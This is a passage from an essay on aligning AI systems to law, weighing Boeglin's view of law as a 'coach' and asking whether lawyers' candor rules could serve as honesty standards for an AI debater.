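Boeglin (2026) argues in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises bad conduct and neglected its use as a "coach" that teaches good conduct. Courts and legislatures have dealt for centuries with people who act for others, and a model can learn from the resulting statutes and decisions. He thinks law can help with problems such as working out whose goals an AI system should serve. That question is useful for an AI debater, which has an assigned side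 but no client. The closest legal answer is that the debater owes its duties to the judge.

The legitimacy argument is weaker for lawyers' ethics than for statutes. State courts adopt the rules, but the American Bar Association drafts them, so the profession may have protected its own interests. Trial lawyers fought the 1980 draft, which would have required more disclosure. The rules also differ from place to place, for example on clients who intend to lie and on one-sided hearings. Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers would have to choose whose law an AI system follows. That choice brings back some of the discretion that the legitimacy argument was meant to remove.

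Boeglin expects critics to object that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and built around human beings. Lawyers' candor rules give these objections some support. The rules let an advocate keep quiet about a damaging fact, and they don't address how to weigh fairness against traffic. They also depend on what a person does "knowingly", which researchers can test in a model only indirectly. Lawyers follow the rules partly because they fear losing their careers, and a developer can't reproduce that fear by training a model on the text of the rules.

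These objections are stronger against copying all of the rules than against using them as a minimum. A developer could adopt the ban on false statements but not the permission to stay silent about damaging facts, which exists largely to protect clients.
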